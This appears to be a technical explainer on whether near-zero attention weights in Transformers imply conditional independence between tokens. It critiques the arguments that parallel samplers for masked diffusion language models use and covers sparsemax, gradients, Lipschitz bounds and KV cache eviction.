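# Attention weights as evidence of conditional independence between tokens in Transformers

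## Attention, masked prediction and conditional independence

Attention weights are numbers inside a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They set how much each part of a text contributes to the network's processing of every other part. A weight of zero means that one word contributes nothing to another at that point in the computation. It does not by itself show that the two words are conditionally independent, which would mean that, given the surrounding text, knowing one of the words does not help predict the other.

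Inferring independence from attention weights became practically important in 2025 and 2026, with language models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. These models run faster when they fill several blanks at once, but the result is reliable only if those blanks do not constrain one another. Because the network already computes attention weights, they seem to offer a way to identify such blanks with little extra computation.

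### How attention weights arise

A Transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the sequence, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes only the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the architecture with a translation model that had six layers on the input side and six on the output side. Large language models since then have had 96 or more.

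Within a layer, attention carries information between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position $i$ by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Queries and keys serve only to compute scores. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$ to keep the numbers moderate. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, so that the weights of one position sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output at position $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

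$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. If the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0 and the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (5, 5), the output is (0.7, 0.6). The third value vector has weight 0, so changing it would not change the output.

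Some attention weights are zero by design. A left-to-right language model must not have access to the words it is supposed to predict, so an attention mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since the exponential of minus infinity is 0, these positions get a weight of 0 for every input, which we call a fixed zero. A computed zero is a weight that is at or near zero for the current input but could be different for another. In exact arithmetic, the softmax of finite scores is never 0, so a computed zero is usually a very small positive number.

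The formula describes a single attention head. A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original model), each with its own matrices, and a position can have a weight near zero in one head and a large weight in another. Vaswani and colleagues concatenated the heads' outputs and multiplied the result by a further matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to computing each head's contribution separately and adding the contributions together. The layer then adds that sum to the vector already at the position, through a residual connection, so information from earlier layers stays available. Finally, a small feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

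Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that attention is the only one of these components that takes in information from other positions. Anything that reaches position $i$ from elsewhere in the text must therefore have passed through a weighted sum like the one above at some layer, which is why the weights look like such a complete record. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

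### Filling several blanks at once

A masked diffusion language model uses the same machinery without the left-to-right mask. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) presented a model of this type called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, in which every position has access to the whole sequence. Its training procedure takes a text, picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 at random, replaces each token with a blank at that rate, and adjusts the network so that the original tokens become more probable. (Masking a token in this sense is unrelated to an attention mask. A blank is a special token, and other positions can attend to it like any other.)

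The model generates text starting from a sequence in which every position is masked. One run of the network, called a forward pass, produces a separate probability distribution over the vocabulary for each masked position. A sampler, which is a procedure outside the network, chooses some of these positions and fills each with a token picked from its distribution. The next pass computes new distributions for the positions that are still masked, and the process repeats until every position is filled.

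Developers are now building such models at a large scale. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced a successor to LLaDA that outperformed earlier models of the same type on average. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) described a model from the wider discrete diffusion family that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces around 20 tokens per forward pass. The main attraction is speed, since revealing a set of tokens together takes a single pass (*PIG*, 2026) instead of one pass per token.

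The difficulty is that the distributions are separate. Training scores the network's prediction at each blank on its own and adds up the scores, so the network learns what is likely in each blank and has no output that states which tokens go together. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, illustrate the consequence with the prompt "The capital of [blank] is [blank]". "France" is a plausible guess for the first blank and "London" for the second, and a sampler that fills both from the same pass may well write them into the same sentence. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that real texts complete the sentence in only two ways, equally often:

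| First blank | Second blank | Probability in real texts | Probability when drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Britain | London | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| France | London | 0 | 0.25 |
| Britain | Paris | 0 | 0.25 |

Half of the sentences are false, even though the model's distribution for each blank is exactly right. The error comes from multiplying the two distributions (the marginals) and treating the product as the joint distribution of the pair. If the sampler reveals "France" first and runs the network again, a good model will put nearly all the probability for the second blank on "Paris". For this reason, *Enabling Approximate Joint Sampling in Diffusion LMs* (2025) treats revealing one token per pass as exact sampling, and attributes the loss of accuracy in parallel sampling to the product of marginals.

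Song and Zhou (2025), in *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms*, describe the same problem outside diffusion, in left-to-right models that predict several upcoming tokens at once. When asked for poker hands with two-word names, such a model may combine "high card" and "full house" into "high house".

### Two kinds of independence

Two unknowns $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if $p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)$ for every combination of values. If the visible text gives "red" a probability of 0.6 in one blank and "seven" a probability of 0.5 in another, independence requires that the two occur together with probability 0.3, and the same multiplication has to work for every other pair of words. Put differently, revealing one of the tokens, whichever it turns out to be, leaves the distribution of the other as it was. For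 a whole set $R$ of blanks, Azangulov, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing*, state the requirement as

$$p(x_R \mid \text{visible text}) = \prod_{i \in R} p(x_i \mid \text{visible text})$$

When the tokens are conditionally independent, drawing them all at once gives the same distribution as drawing them one by one. Otherwise, as in the table, drawing them at once produces some combinations too often and others too rarely.

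Whether two tokens are independent can depend on what is already known. Two fair coins are independent, but once someone reports that they landed the same way up, seeing one reveals the other. Visible text can also remove a dependence. In "Berlin is the capital of [blank], and the capital of [blank] is Berlin", both blanks hold the same word, but the text already determines each of them, so knowing one adds no information about the other and a sampler can safely fill both at once. Conditional independence therefore differs from being unrelated in meaning, and it can change whenever the sampler reveals a token. Song and Zhou suggest that a diffusion model could reveal only a few tokens at first and more per pass later, when the remaining blanks are closer to independent.

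Checking the full condition takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of blanks. Azangulov and colleagues therefore work with a weaker property, contextual independence, which concerns only the value drawn. $X$ is contextually independent of $Y$ at the value $y$ if $p(X \mid Y = y) = p(X)$. Suppose that $Y$ is "a" half of the time and "b" or "c" a quarter of the time each, and that $X$ is a coin toss that is fair when $Y$ is "a", always heads when $Y$ is "b" and always tails when $Y$ is "c". The overall probability of heads is 0.5. Learning that $Y$ is "a" does not change this probability, while learning that $Y$ is "b" raises it to 1. So $X$ is contextually independent of $Y$ at "a", even though the two are not independent. $X$ and $Y$ are independent exactly when the equation holds at every value that $Y$ can take.

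### Two distances between predictions

Real predictions seldom stay exactly the same when a token changes, so researchers need a measure of how far they have moved. The most common in this literature is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. If revealing a token moves a two-way prediction from 50/50 to 75/25, the divergence of the new prediction from the old is about 0.19 bits. In the opposite order it is about 0.21 bits, since the measure is not symmetric. (Azangulov and colleagues write their test in one order when they explain it and in the other when they set out the algorithm; for small shifts the difference is slight.) The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$. It is symmetric, lies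 between 0 and 1, and equals 0.25 in the same example, which means that no event has changed its probability by more than 25 percentage points.

How much such a shift matters depends on the sampler. A greedy sampler, the kind *PIG* studies, always takes the most probable token, so it picks the same word whether that word's probability is 0.75 or 0.95. A sampler that draws at random according to the probabilities picks the word more often at 0.95.

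Both measures also apply to pairs of tokens. In the capital example, the joint distribution in real texts has a KL divergence of 1 bit from the product of the marginals, and the total variation distance is 0.5, the share of false sentences. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the KL error of parallel sampling into two parts. The first is the sum of the model's errors at the individual blanks. The second is the divergence between the true joint distribution and the product of its true marginals, which would remain even if the model made no errors. Statisticians call this second part total correlation, and it accounts for the whole 1 bit in the capital example.

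Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) proved in *ParallelBench* that, however good a model is, its KL error is at least the total correlation of the tokens it reveals together, summed over all steps. This lower bound is zero only when the tokens revealed in each step are conditionally independent, which is trivially true when each step reveals one token. Their simplest example is writing out a list in random order. With four items, a perfect model that fills all four places in one pass produces a valid ordering about 9% of the time, because it usually repeats an item. Filling two places per pass raises this to 37.5%, and filling one at a time raises it to 100%. For longer lists, the success rate at two per pass falls towards zero, and a version of LLaDA fine-tuned on the task showed the same decline. Copying a list has a total correlation of zero at any length, so an ideal model can do it in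 one pass.

### Three claims about a pair of positions

It is now possible to separate three claims that are easy to confuse when someone remarks that position $i$ "ignores" position $j$.

*Zero attention* from position $i$ to position $j$ means only that, in a given head and layer and for a given input, the value vector at $j$ adds nothing to the weighted sum at $i$. Anyone with access to the network can check this from the attention weights.

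*An unchanged prediction* means that the probabilities at position $i$ would stay the same if we replaced the token at position $j$ and reran the network through all its layers. Testing this takes at least one more forward pass, and a complete test takes one for every other token that could appear at $j$.

*Conditional independence* is a property of a probability distribution over texts, either the distribution of real texts or the one that the model's predictions imply. The tokens at $i$ and $j$ are conditionally independent if, given the visible text, knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. A sampler needs this property when both positions are still masked.

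The capital example shows that an unchanged prediction does not imply conditional independence. While both blanks are empty, the first contains no country for the second to draw on, so a network could correctly predict "Paris" and "London" at 50/50 from the words "The capital of" alone, with almost no attention from the second blank to the first. Yet revealing the token in either blank determines the other. Azangulov et al. and Kim et al. have nevertheless argued from negligible attention to conditional independence, and some samplers already use attention weights to choose which blanks to fill together. The open question is when zero attention is good evidence for an unchanged prediction, and when it is good evidence for conditional independence.

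## The argument from zero attention to conditional independence

Azangulov and colleagues use the argument to justify testing many blanks against a whole group in a single run. Their sampler, PUNT, tentatively fills a group of blanks, reruns the network and uses the KL divergence to check whether the predictions at other blanks have changed. With 1,024 blanks, this takes about ten runs per step instead of about a thousand.

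The shortcut has a weak point. Suppose that filling blanks A and B together leaves the prediction at C unchanged, and that PUNT then decides not to fill B in this step after all. It still treats C as safe to fill alongside A, although it has never tested A alone. The authors therefore assume what they call independence stability. Let $i$ be a blank, $U$ a set of other blanks and $y_U$ the tokens tentatively placed there. The assumption is that

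$$\text{if } p_i(\cdot \mid y_U, \text{visible text}) = p_i(\cdot \mid \text{visible text}), \text{ then } p_i(\cdot \mid y_W, \text{visible text}) = p_i(\cdot \mid \text{visible text})$$

for every smaller set $W$ inside $U$. Probability theory does not guarantee this, since two tokens can shift a prediction in opposite directions and cancel out. Azangulov and colleagues nevertheless call it "a direct consequence of the Transformer architecture's attention mechanism", and the argument from zero attention is their reason.

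Attention has no other role in PUNT. Each test compares predictions without using attention weights, so a flaw in the argument would not make the test less informative. It would undermine only the inference that what holds for a group that passed also holds for its parts.

### From one head to the whole network

The argument starts from the fact that a weight of zero from position $i$ to position $j$ removes the value vector at $j$ from the head's weighted sum. Azangulov and colleagues describe this, correctly, as the absence of *direct* influence, meaning influence through a single attention step. The prediction at $i$ stays the same if the final vector there does. (The authors write "if and only if" here, which is almost right: a softmax also gives the same probabilities when every score rises by the same amount.)

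A zero in one head leaves the other heads free to carry information from $j$. The authors therefore require the total attention from $i$ to the set $U$ to be negligible in all heads and all layers, which they write as

$$\sum_{u \in U} \alpha_{iu} < \delta$$

for some small positive number $\delta$. The formula has no index for the head or the layer, so it is easiest to read as a condition that each head in each layer must meet. They give no value for $\delta$ and do not work out how far a prediction can move when the total stays below it.

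Even this stricter condition covers only what position $i$ takes directly from $U$. A visible word elsewhere in the text could take in information from $U$ in an early layer, and position $i$ could then attend to that word in a later one. To block this indirect route, the authors draw on research on caching, which stores vectors from one run of the network for use in the next.

In a left-to-right model, caching is exact because the attention mask prevents a new token from changing the vectors at earlier positions. A masked diffusion model has no such attention mask, so filling one blank can change the vectors at every position. Azangulov and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025) and Ma and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the query, key and value vectors of visible tokens remain stable while a model generates text. If those vectors do not change when the sampler fills $U$, they cannot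 carry information about the new tokens to $i$.

The premise that vectors are stable is an observation about particular models in use, whereas the weighted sum is part of the architecture and holds for any Transformer, trained or not. The stability is also approximate, because a stored vector can be close enough for generating text without being identical to a newly computed one. So independence stability does not follow from the attention mechanism alone, even if every other step is sound.

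The premise also concerns only visible tokens. Early in generation, most positions outside the prompt are still masked, and masked positions can relay information too. The authors report that the vectors at masked positions also stay stable, but they observed this at positions that had already passed PUNT's test and been selected for filling.

### What "if and only if" adds

Azangulov and colleagues conclude from these steps that the token at $i$ is conditionally independent of the tokens at $U$, given the visible text, if and only if the total attention from $i$ to $U$ is negligible. They then restate this as an equation between two predictions at $i$, one with the tokens $y_U$ in place and one without. Because that equation concerns the particular tokens that the sampler has drawn, it expresses contextual independence, the weaker of the two properties, although the sentence before it uses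 the term for the stronger one. The restatement also treats exact equality as equivalent to attention that is only negligible. The paper's appendix is more careful and concludes that the predictions are approximately equal.

"If and only if" combines two claims. The first is that negligible attention leaves the prediction unchanged, which the steps above support. The second is the converse, that the prediction stays unchanged only if attention is negligible. The paper gives no separate argument for the converse, and it does not follow from the weighted sum, because a token can have a large weight without its contribution changing the prediction.

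An exception in the paper illustrates the gap. The models it covers fill the unused space after an answer with end-of-sequence tokens. Once one of these is visible to the left of position $i$, the token at $i$ is also an end-of-sequence token with probability 1. The prediction at $i$ cannot change, so independence stability holds there however large the attention weights are. The paper excludes these positions and applies the attention argument only to ordinary tokens.

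All of this comes from the October 2025 version. Azangulov and colleagues are more modest in the abstract, which is the same in that version and at ICLR 2026. They describe their method there as "approximate conditional independence testing" and do not mention attention.

### From a set to its parts

The last step is short. A softmax never produces a negative number, so leaving some positions out of a sum of attention weights cannot make the sum larger. For any $W$ inside $U$,

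$$\sum_{w \in W} \alpha_{iw} \;\le\; \sum_{u \in U} \alpha_{iu} \;<\; \delta$$

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot cancel when added. If the weights from $i$ to three blanks are 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002, they add up to 0.009, and any one or two of them total less. This would fail with negative weights, since 0.3 and −0.3 add up to zero although neither is small. The value vectors that the weights multiply can still cancel.

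The inequality is correct. To get independence stability out of it, however, one has to begin where the assumption begins, with a prediction that did not change when the sampler filled $U$. The full chain is then:

- the prediction at $i$ is the same with and without the tokens at $U$;
- therefore the attention from $i$ to $U$ is negligible;
- therefore the attention from $i$ to $W$ is negligible;
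- therefore the prediction at $i$ is the same with and without the tokens at $W$.

The appendix starts from the second line. The step from the first line to the second requires the converse claim, which has no argument of its own. If a prediction can stay unchanged while attention to $U$ is large, this step fails and the inequality cannot be applied.

Another difficulty is that the chain involves three runs of the network, each with its own attention weights. In one run all of $U$ is blank, in another all of it holds tokens, and in the third only $W$ does. The inequality compares weights within a single run, but a blank and a word have different keys, so the weights change when the sampler replaces one with the other. In the example, the weight of 0.004 might come from the run in which all three positions hold words. The weight on the first position could be higher when only that position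 is filled. The argument requires the weights to be negligible in every run it compares, and the inequality cannot guarantee that.

### Low attention as a missing edge

Kim and colleagues rely more heavily on attention, because their sampler, DAPD, uses the weights to choose which blanks to fill together. DAPD avoids the extra runs that PUNT uses for testing, but a wrong inference from attention affects the text directly.

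DAPD treats the blanks as nodes of a dependency graph. In the type of graph it uses, a Markov random field, a missing edge between two nodes means that the two variables are conditionally independent given *all* the others. Attention has a direction and such a graph has none, so Kim and colleagues average the two weights for each pair:

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_{ij} + \alpha_{ji})$$

They draw an edge if this score exceeds a threshold. In their main experiments, the threshold starts at 0.01 for LLaDA and, in most tasks, at 0.005 for Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters. It rises as generation proceeds. Weights of 0.03 in one direction and 0.001 in the other give a score of 0.0155, which is enough for an edge at the start but may not be later. The threshold starts low because an unnecessary edge only slows generation, by making the sampler fill two blanks separately when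 it could have filled them together, while a missing edge can lead to contradictory words.

Their justification resembles that of Azangulov and colleagues, in a more cautious form. If attention between $i$ and $j$ is negligible, the network gives little weight to the vector at $j$ when it forms the one that predicts the token at $i$. Once the remaining tokens are known, they reason, the prediction at $i$ should hardly depend on whether $j$ is visible:

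$$p(X_i \mid X_j, X_{\text{rest}}) \approx p(X_i \mid X_{\text{rest}})$$

Here $X_{\text{rest}}$ stands for all the other tokens. If the two sides are equal for every possible token at $j$, this is full conditional independence. Kim and colleagues call the reasoning an intuition and attention a proxy. They do not need the converse claim for safety, because large attention without dependence only adds an unnecessary edge.

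However, the formula does not quite match how the sampler uses it. With 200 blanks left, $X_{\text{rest}}$ includes the tokens at the 198 blanks other than the two being compared, but the attention weights come from a run in which all 200 are empty. Low attention between two blanks in that run is at best indirect evidence about what the network would do with a nearly complete text.

DAPD also averages the scores over all heads and the last 30% of the layers. If one head in a hundred has a weight of 0.8 in both directions and the other ninety-nine have zero weight, the score is 0.008, which is too low for DAPD to draw an edge at the starting threshold for LLaDA. Azangulov and colleagues require negligible attention in every head, so they would not regard such a pair as independent.

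Even if the graph is correct, two tokens with no edge between them may depend on each other while other tokens are blank. Take the sentence "The capital of [blank] is [blank] and its currency is the [blank]", and suppose that the country can only be France or Japan. The capital and the currency are independent given the country, so the graph has no edge between them. But while the country is blank, "Paris" makes "euro" certain, and a sampler that fills only the capital and the currency from the same run may write "Paris" and "yen". The two would be independent without knowledge of the country only if the graph contained no path between them.

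Kim and colleagues acknowledge this but still require only that two blanks share no edge. Checking for paths takes computation and would leave groups too small to save much time, and they consider dependence through indirect paths alone to be negligible in natural language, though they give no figures for this. The order in which DAPD fills blanks offers some protection. It gives priority to blanks with high total scores, weighted by the model's confidence, so in this example it would tend to fill the country first and leave the other two for the next run.

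### Attention as a measure of dependence in a corpus

Berman and Stapleton (2026) read attention the same way outside text generation. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* studied byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. They derived a formula for the entropy of a text, a measure of how unpredictable its tokens are, assuming that the tokens are independent. They trained GPT-2, a left-to-right model, on film reviews with different numbers of merges and examined its attention to see how far real text departs from that assumption.

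Berman and Stapleton interpret the score between two different positions as a measure of statistical dependence. They take the tokens to be largely independent if most of these scores are much smaller than a position's score for itself. For nearby tokens, the scores moved towards zero as the number of merges grew, and they concluded that longer tokens depend less on their neighbours.

That may well be true, but attention is weak evidence for it. They state their criterion for scores before the softmax, where a score of zero still produces a positive weight. If a position has a score of 5 for itself and 0 for each of 99 others, the others together still receive 40% of its attention. The values they plot are normalised, which avoids this problem, but they left out distant tokens, and a lower weight on nearby tokens can also mean that more of the weight has gone to distant ones. The entropy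 formula gives some indirect support, because it overestimates the model's entropy about threefold after 100 merges but comes close after many more. Berman and Stapleton attribute the early error partly to dependence between tokens and partly to word frequencies that do not yet follow the pattern the formula assumes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dependence.

Their claim also concerns independence on average across a corpus, without conditioning on any visible text, but sampling requires knowing whether two particular blanks in one sentence are independent given the text that is visible.

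### The premises

The arguments for samplers rest on the following premises:

1. A weight near zero, and not only a weight of exactly zero, makes one position's direct contribution to another negligible.
2. If the weights from position $i$ to a set of blanks are negligible in every head and layer, no information about those blanks reaches $i$ through other positions. Azangulov and colleagues support this with the stability of the vectors at visible tokens.
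3. Weights that are negligible in one run of the network remain negligible after the sampler has filled some or all of the blanks.
4. A prediction stays unchanged only if attention is negligible. Azangulov and colleagues need this to derive independence stability.
5. A prediction at one blank that does not change when the sampler fills another is sufficient evidence that it can fill both at once.
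6. An average over many heads and layers does not hide a dependence that only a few heads carry. DAPD relies on this.
7. Two blanks that would be independent if all the others were known are also close to independent while the others are empty. DAPD relies on this as well.

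## Zero and near-zero weights within one layer

The first premise is that a weight near zero makes one position's direct contribution to another negligible. We can test this in one head of one layer by holding the vectors at every position except $j$ fixed and asking how much the token at $j$ can change the head's output at position $i$.

### Fixed zeros and computed zeros

When a mask produces the zero, as in a left-to-right model, the token at $j$ cannot affect the output at the earlier position, because the mask depends on the order of the positions and not on the words. The same mask applies in every head and layer, so later tokens cannot affect earlier positions indirectly either.

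Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA have no causal mask, so the zeros that a sampler finds in them are computed zeros. These depend on the token at $j$, because the network computes the key at $j$ from the vector at that position. Suppose that position $i$ can attend to only two positions, $j$ and another whose score is 0. If $j$ has a score of −10, its weight is about 0.00005. If changing only the token at $j$ gives it a key that raises the score to 3, the weight becomes about 0.95, and $j$ supplies most of the output.

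This matters for samplers because filling a blank replaces its key. In the first layer, the vector at a blank encodes only the blank token and its position, so the weight on it cannot reflect the word that will fill it. In later layers, the vector may also contain the network's prediction of that word. Even then, the word may receive a much larger weight than the blank did.

### Exact zeros without a mask

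Softmax never gives a finite score a weight of exactly zero. (A computer may round a tiny weight down to zero, but another token at $j$ can still reverse this.) Some other functions do produce exact zeros. Sparsemax, the subject of *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \max(s_{ij} - \tau,\, 0)$$

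Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of position $j$ for position $i$, and $\tau$ takes the value that makes the weights sum to 1. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) used a more general family called entmax, with a parameter that moves it from softmax at one end to sparsemax and beyond, and let the network learn that parameter during training. In the two-position example, softmax and sparsemax give $j$ the following weights:

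| Score of $j$ (the other position has 0) | Softmax weight of $j$ | Sparsemax weight of $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| −9 | 0.00012 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 |

An exact zero of this kind offers a limited guarantee. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) proved that, except at isolated boundary points, a small change in the score of a zero-weight position does not change any of the weights. In the example, the score of $j$ can rise from −10 to −1 before $j$ receives any weight. While the score is below −1, changes to the value vector at $j$ have no effect either. With softmax, the same rise in score would increase the weight of $j$ from 0.00005 to about 0.27.

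Replacing one token with another is usually not a small change. If the new token has a score of 3, it takes all the weight under sparsemax, which is an even larger jump than under softmax. Sparse attention shows exactly which positions contributed for the present input, but its zeros are still computed from that input and may not hold for another.

### Why gradients miss the same change

A common way to measure sensitivity is the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when some quantity inside the network changes very slightly. For softmax, the derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is

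$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}(1 - \alpha_{ij})$$

At a weight of 0.00005, the derivative is also about 0.00005. Linear extrapolation from a score of −10 to a score of 3 predicts that the weight will rise by 0.0006, but it rises by 0.95, about 1,600 times as much.

The derivative of the head's whole output has the same weakness. A derivation in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) implies that the derivative of the output $h$ with respect to the score of $j$ is $\alpha_{ij}(v_j - h)$. The attention weight is a factor in this expression, so a small weight tends to produce a small gradient. An analyst who has already found a small weight therefore learns little more from finding a small gradient.

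Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, calculated how much weight can move between positions when all the scores change slightly. If one position holds all but a share $\kappa$ of the weight, and $\kappa$ is at most one half, this sensitivity is $4\kappa(1-\kappa)$ on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example it is about 0.0002. Emadi also measured sensitivity while training three models with 774 million parameters. Each position's largest weight rose on average from 0.010 to 0.174, but sensitivity stayed close to its maximum for at least half of the positions sampled in each layer. Attention can therefore become much more concentrated and still be sensitive to small changes in the scores.

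*AtP* (2024) used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a query or key with the corresponding vector from another text, and found that the estimates missed many large effects where the softmax was nearly flat. It fixed this by recomputing the softmax with the new query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, recomputing the softmax gives the correct weight of 0.95. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) found that gradients can also be small because shifting weight between positions that affect the output in nearly the same way changes the output little, even if the output depends strongly on each weight.

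### How far a small weight can move the output

For deletion, unlike replacement, one can calculate the effect exactly. Let $U$ be a set of positions with total weight $w$. Let $\bar v_U$ be the weighted mean of the value vectors inside the set and $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$ the weighted mean of those outside it. The head's output is a mixture of the two:

$$h = w\,\bar v_U + (1-w)\,\bar v_{\text{rest}}$$

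If we delete $U$ and scale up the remaining weights so that they again sum to 1, the output becomes $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$. The change is therefore

$$\bar v_{\text{rest}} - h = w\,(\bar v_{\text{rest}} - \bar v_U)$$

The output moves by the total weight of the set times the distance between the two means. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026) proved an equivalent formula in *DropKV*. When no value vector is longer than $C$, the distance between the means is at most $2C$, so the output moves by at most $2Cw$, the bound stated in *ForesightKV* (2026).

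The size of the value vectors matters as much as the weight. Suppose each value vector is a single number, token $j$ has a weight of 0.01, and the weighted mean of the other tokens' values is 2. If the value at $j$ is 3, deleting $j$ changes the output from 2.01 to 2. If the value is 300, the output changes from 4.98 to 2. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) also accounts for the matrix that the layer applies to each head's output, because this matrix can stretch a change in some directions and shrink it in others.

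Many small weights can also add up. If 10,000 positions each have a weight of 0.00005, together they hold half of the total weight, and *ResKV* (2026) warns that deleting many such positions can remove a substantial part of the output. Azangulov and colleagues' condition covers this case because it applies to the sum over the whole set. DAPD compares blanks in pairs, so 30 blanks could each stay just below its starting threshold for LLaDA (0.01) and together receive more than a quarter of a position's attention.

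The contributions inside a set may instead cancel. Zhang and colleagues checked, in three language models, whether the changes caused by deleting individual low-attention tokens all point partly in a common direction. Changes that do so cannot cancel completely. They did for 91% of the combinations of layer, head and query position in Llama-3.1-8B and in a version of Mistral-7B, and for 77% in Qwen2.5-7B. The common component was usually weak, so the changes could still partly cancel.

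A sampler that fills a blank does not delete anything. It replaces one key and value vector with another. Suppose that the total weight of $U$ is $w$ before the replacement and $w'$ after it, and that the mean value inside the set changes from $\bar v_U$ to $\bar v'_U$. As long as the query at $i$ and the vectors outside the set stay the same, the mean outside the set does too, and the output changes by

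$$h' - h = w'(\bar v'_U - \bar v_{\text{rest}}) - w(\bar v_U - \bar v_{\text{rest}})$$

This is small if *both* weights are small and the value vectors are moderate in size. A small $w$ limits only the second term. In the earlier example, $w$ is 0.00005 and $w'$ is 0.95, so the first term accounts for nearly all of the change. For filling blanks, the first premise therefore depends on the third, that weights stay negligible after the sampler inserts the tokens.

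*AgentKVShift* (2026) gives a bound on the change in the output that does not require measuring the second weight. It depends on the length of the query, the length of the value vectors, and the largest changes in any key and any value. Attention weights do not appear in the bound, so low attention does not make it tighter. In the example, the score rises by 13, and the bound allows the output to move by at least 13 times the length of the longest value vector. A weighted average of such vectors can move by at most twice that length, so the bound rules nothing out in this example.

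### Normalisation and later layers

A small change in one head's output may not stay small in the prediction, because layer normalisation can magnify it. The layer adds the head's output to the vector already at position $i$, and the network normalises the vector before or after this step. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10, a change of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.001, but if it is 0.02, the same change grows to about 0.5. Emadi's upper limit on this growth depends on a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a common setting of 0.00001 and no further scaling, the limit is a factor of about 316, which matters only for vectors whose entries are almost equal.

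A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proved that this constant is 1/2 for softmax alone under all the usual measures of distance. Attention as a whole can amplify input changes more than softmax does, because it also multiplies queries by keys and weights by values.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) showed that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. For example, when the vector at $i$ is zero, its scores are all zero and its weights are equal, however large the other vectors are. A slight change at $i$ then shifts the weights, and the effect on the output grows without limit as the other vectors get larger. The paper proposed scores based on the distance between vectors, which give a finite constant.

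*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that standard attention also has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are limited in size. This case is more relevant because normalisation limits the size of the vectors that enter an attention layer. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proved that the constant near a given input grows at most with the square root of the text's length. On real text, in BERT and GPT-2, it grew roughly with the fourth root. At that rate, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the constant by about 3, compared with the theoretical maximum of 10. Emadi obtained a bound that does not depend explicitly on length by measuring the largest change at any position instead of adding up the changes at all positions.

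Over many layers these factors multiply. If each of 32 layers enlarged a change by 20%, the final change would be about 340 times as large. Keeping it below 0.01 would then require a weight below about 0.00003 in the first layer, assuming a distance of 1 between the two mean values. These are worst cases, and most changes probably grow much less or shrink. Still, the threshold $\delta$ that Azangulov and colleagues leave unspecified cannot be a single number for every model, because it depends on the value vectors and on all of the network's later computation.

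### Deleting low-attention tokens from a model's memory

To save memory, engineers have tested on a large scale whether models can do without tokens that receive little attention. A left-to-right model stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which grows with the text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 gigabytes in Phi-3-mini, whose parameters take up only 7. Many systems therefore delete, or "evict", some of the entries, commonly those that have received the least attention.

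Deleting an entry mainly tests direct influence, because it prevents later positions from attending to the entry, but the vectors at other positions may already contain information about the deleted token. The test also differs from filling blanks because the system removes a token instead of replacing it, and assesses the token by its past attention even though the damage depends on the attention it would have received later.

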